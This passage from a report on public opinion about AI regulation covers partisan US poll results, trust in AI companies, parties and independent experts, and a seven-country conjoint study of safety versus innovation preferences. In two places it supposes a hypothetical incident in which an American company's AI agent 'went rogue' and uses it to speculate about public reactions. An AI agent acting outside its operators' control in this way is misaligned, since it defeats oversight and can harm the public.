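Republicans support some measures more than Democrats do. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats wanted export controls to keep AI technology from America's adversaries. More Republicans also wanted cybersecurity requirements for developers (71% to 65%). If investigators blamed China for an AI-enabled cyberattack, support for export controls might rise most among Republicans. If an American company's AI agent went rogue, there would be no foreign enemy to blame, and the parties might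 differ mainly over whether to blame the administration.

### Whom people trust to act

Most people already distrust AI companies, so an incident that exposes a careless developer may confirm their opinion without changing it. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 45% had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had not much, and 3% had a lot. The previous November, Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025) had found that 70% of likely voters distrusted AI companies to give safety enough priority, including 78% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans.

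Distrust over AI extends to politicians as well as companies. Labow reports that 23% of Americans trusted the Democrats more to handle AI and 21% trusted the Republicans more, while 39% trusted neither party to do a good job. The Associated Press's story on the same poll reports that 31% approved of President Trump's handling of AI and 67% disapproved. Yet about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for government to keep AI under human control, so many people evidently want government to do this even though they don't expect its current leaders to do it well.

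This may explain why independent experts are popular. When Navigator asked people to choose the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, 48% picked experts from outside government and the industry. A new federal agency came next with 33%. AI companies and an international organization each got 21%, and 17% trusted none of the options. After an incident, a proposal for independent inspections could therefore win more support than a proposal for the same inspections by a government department.

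It's unclear whether trust in government or companies affects how much regulation people want. In the 2023 American survey by Bullock and colleagues, people who trusted government more and companies less were somewhat more supportive of slowing AI. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between either kind of trust and support for regulation. But they asked whether AI requires regulation at all, and most people already agree that it does. Trust may matter more to whether people support strict measures.

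### What people want in other countries

The preference for safety exists in most of the seven countries Lundgren and Tallberg studied: Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They asked each participant to compare nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal aimed either to protect people from harm or to promote innovation. Governments or technology firms would write the rules, which would apply either nationally or internationally. The researchers combined these features at random, which let them measure how much each one affected people's choices.

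Participants chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. That understates the preference, because in about 43% of the pairs both proposals had the same aim, so participants couldn't express one. When the aims differed, the safety proposal must have won about 60% of the time:

$$0.5 + \frac{0.06}{0.57} \approx 0.605$$

Here 0.06 is half of the 12-point difference, and 0.57 is the share of pairs with different aims. A clear majority of choices went to safety and about two in five to innovation, which is far from the near-consensus in polls that ask only whether safety is important.

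The preference was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, and weaker in India. In China, the difference was too small to be statistically significant. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people there might be more willing to accept the risk for the sake of growth, even after an incident, but they didn't test how people respond to incidents.

Overall, people preferred international rules to national ones, but this preference was only about a quarter as strong as their preference for safety. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international rules. Interest was lowest in the two countries that lead in AI, with Americans showing no clear preference and Chinese participants preferring national rules. The AI Policy Institute found that 55% of American voters support coordination with allies, which is compatible with this result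 because a person can welcome cooperation in principle without choosing it over national rules.

Preferences for who should write the rules also varied by country. People in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred governments, Brazilians slightly preferred technology firms, and Indians and South Africans had no significant preference. After the same rogue-agent incident, Germans might ask for an international agreement written by governments, while many Brazilians might be content to let the industry fix the problem.

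Participants judged separate proposals for AI in workplaces, policing and war. The preference for international rules was strongest for war, where one country's systems can harm another country's people. A terrorist attack or cyberattack that crossed a border might strengthen that preference for the same reason.
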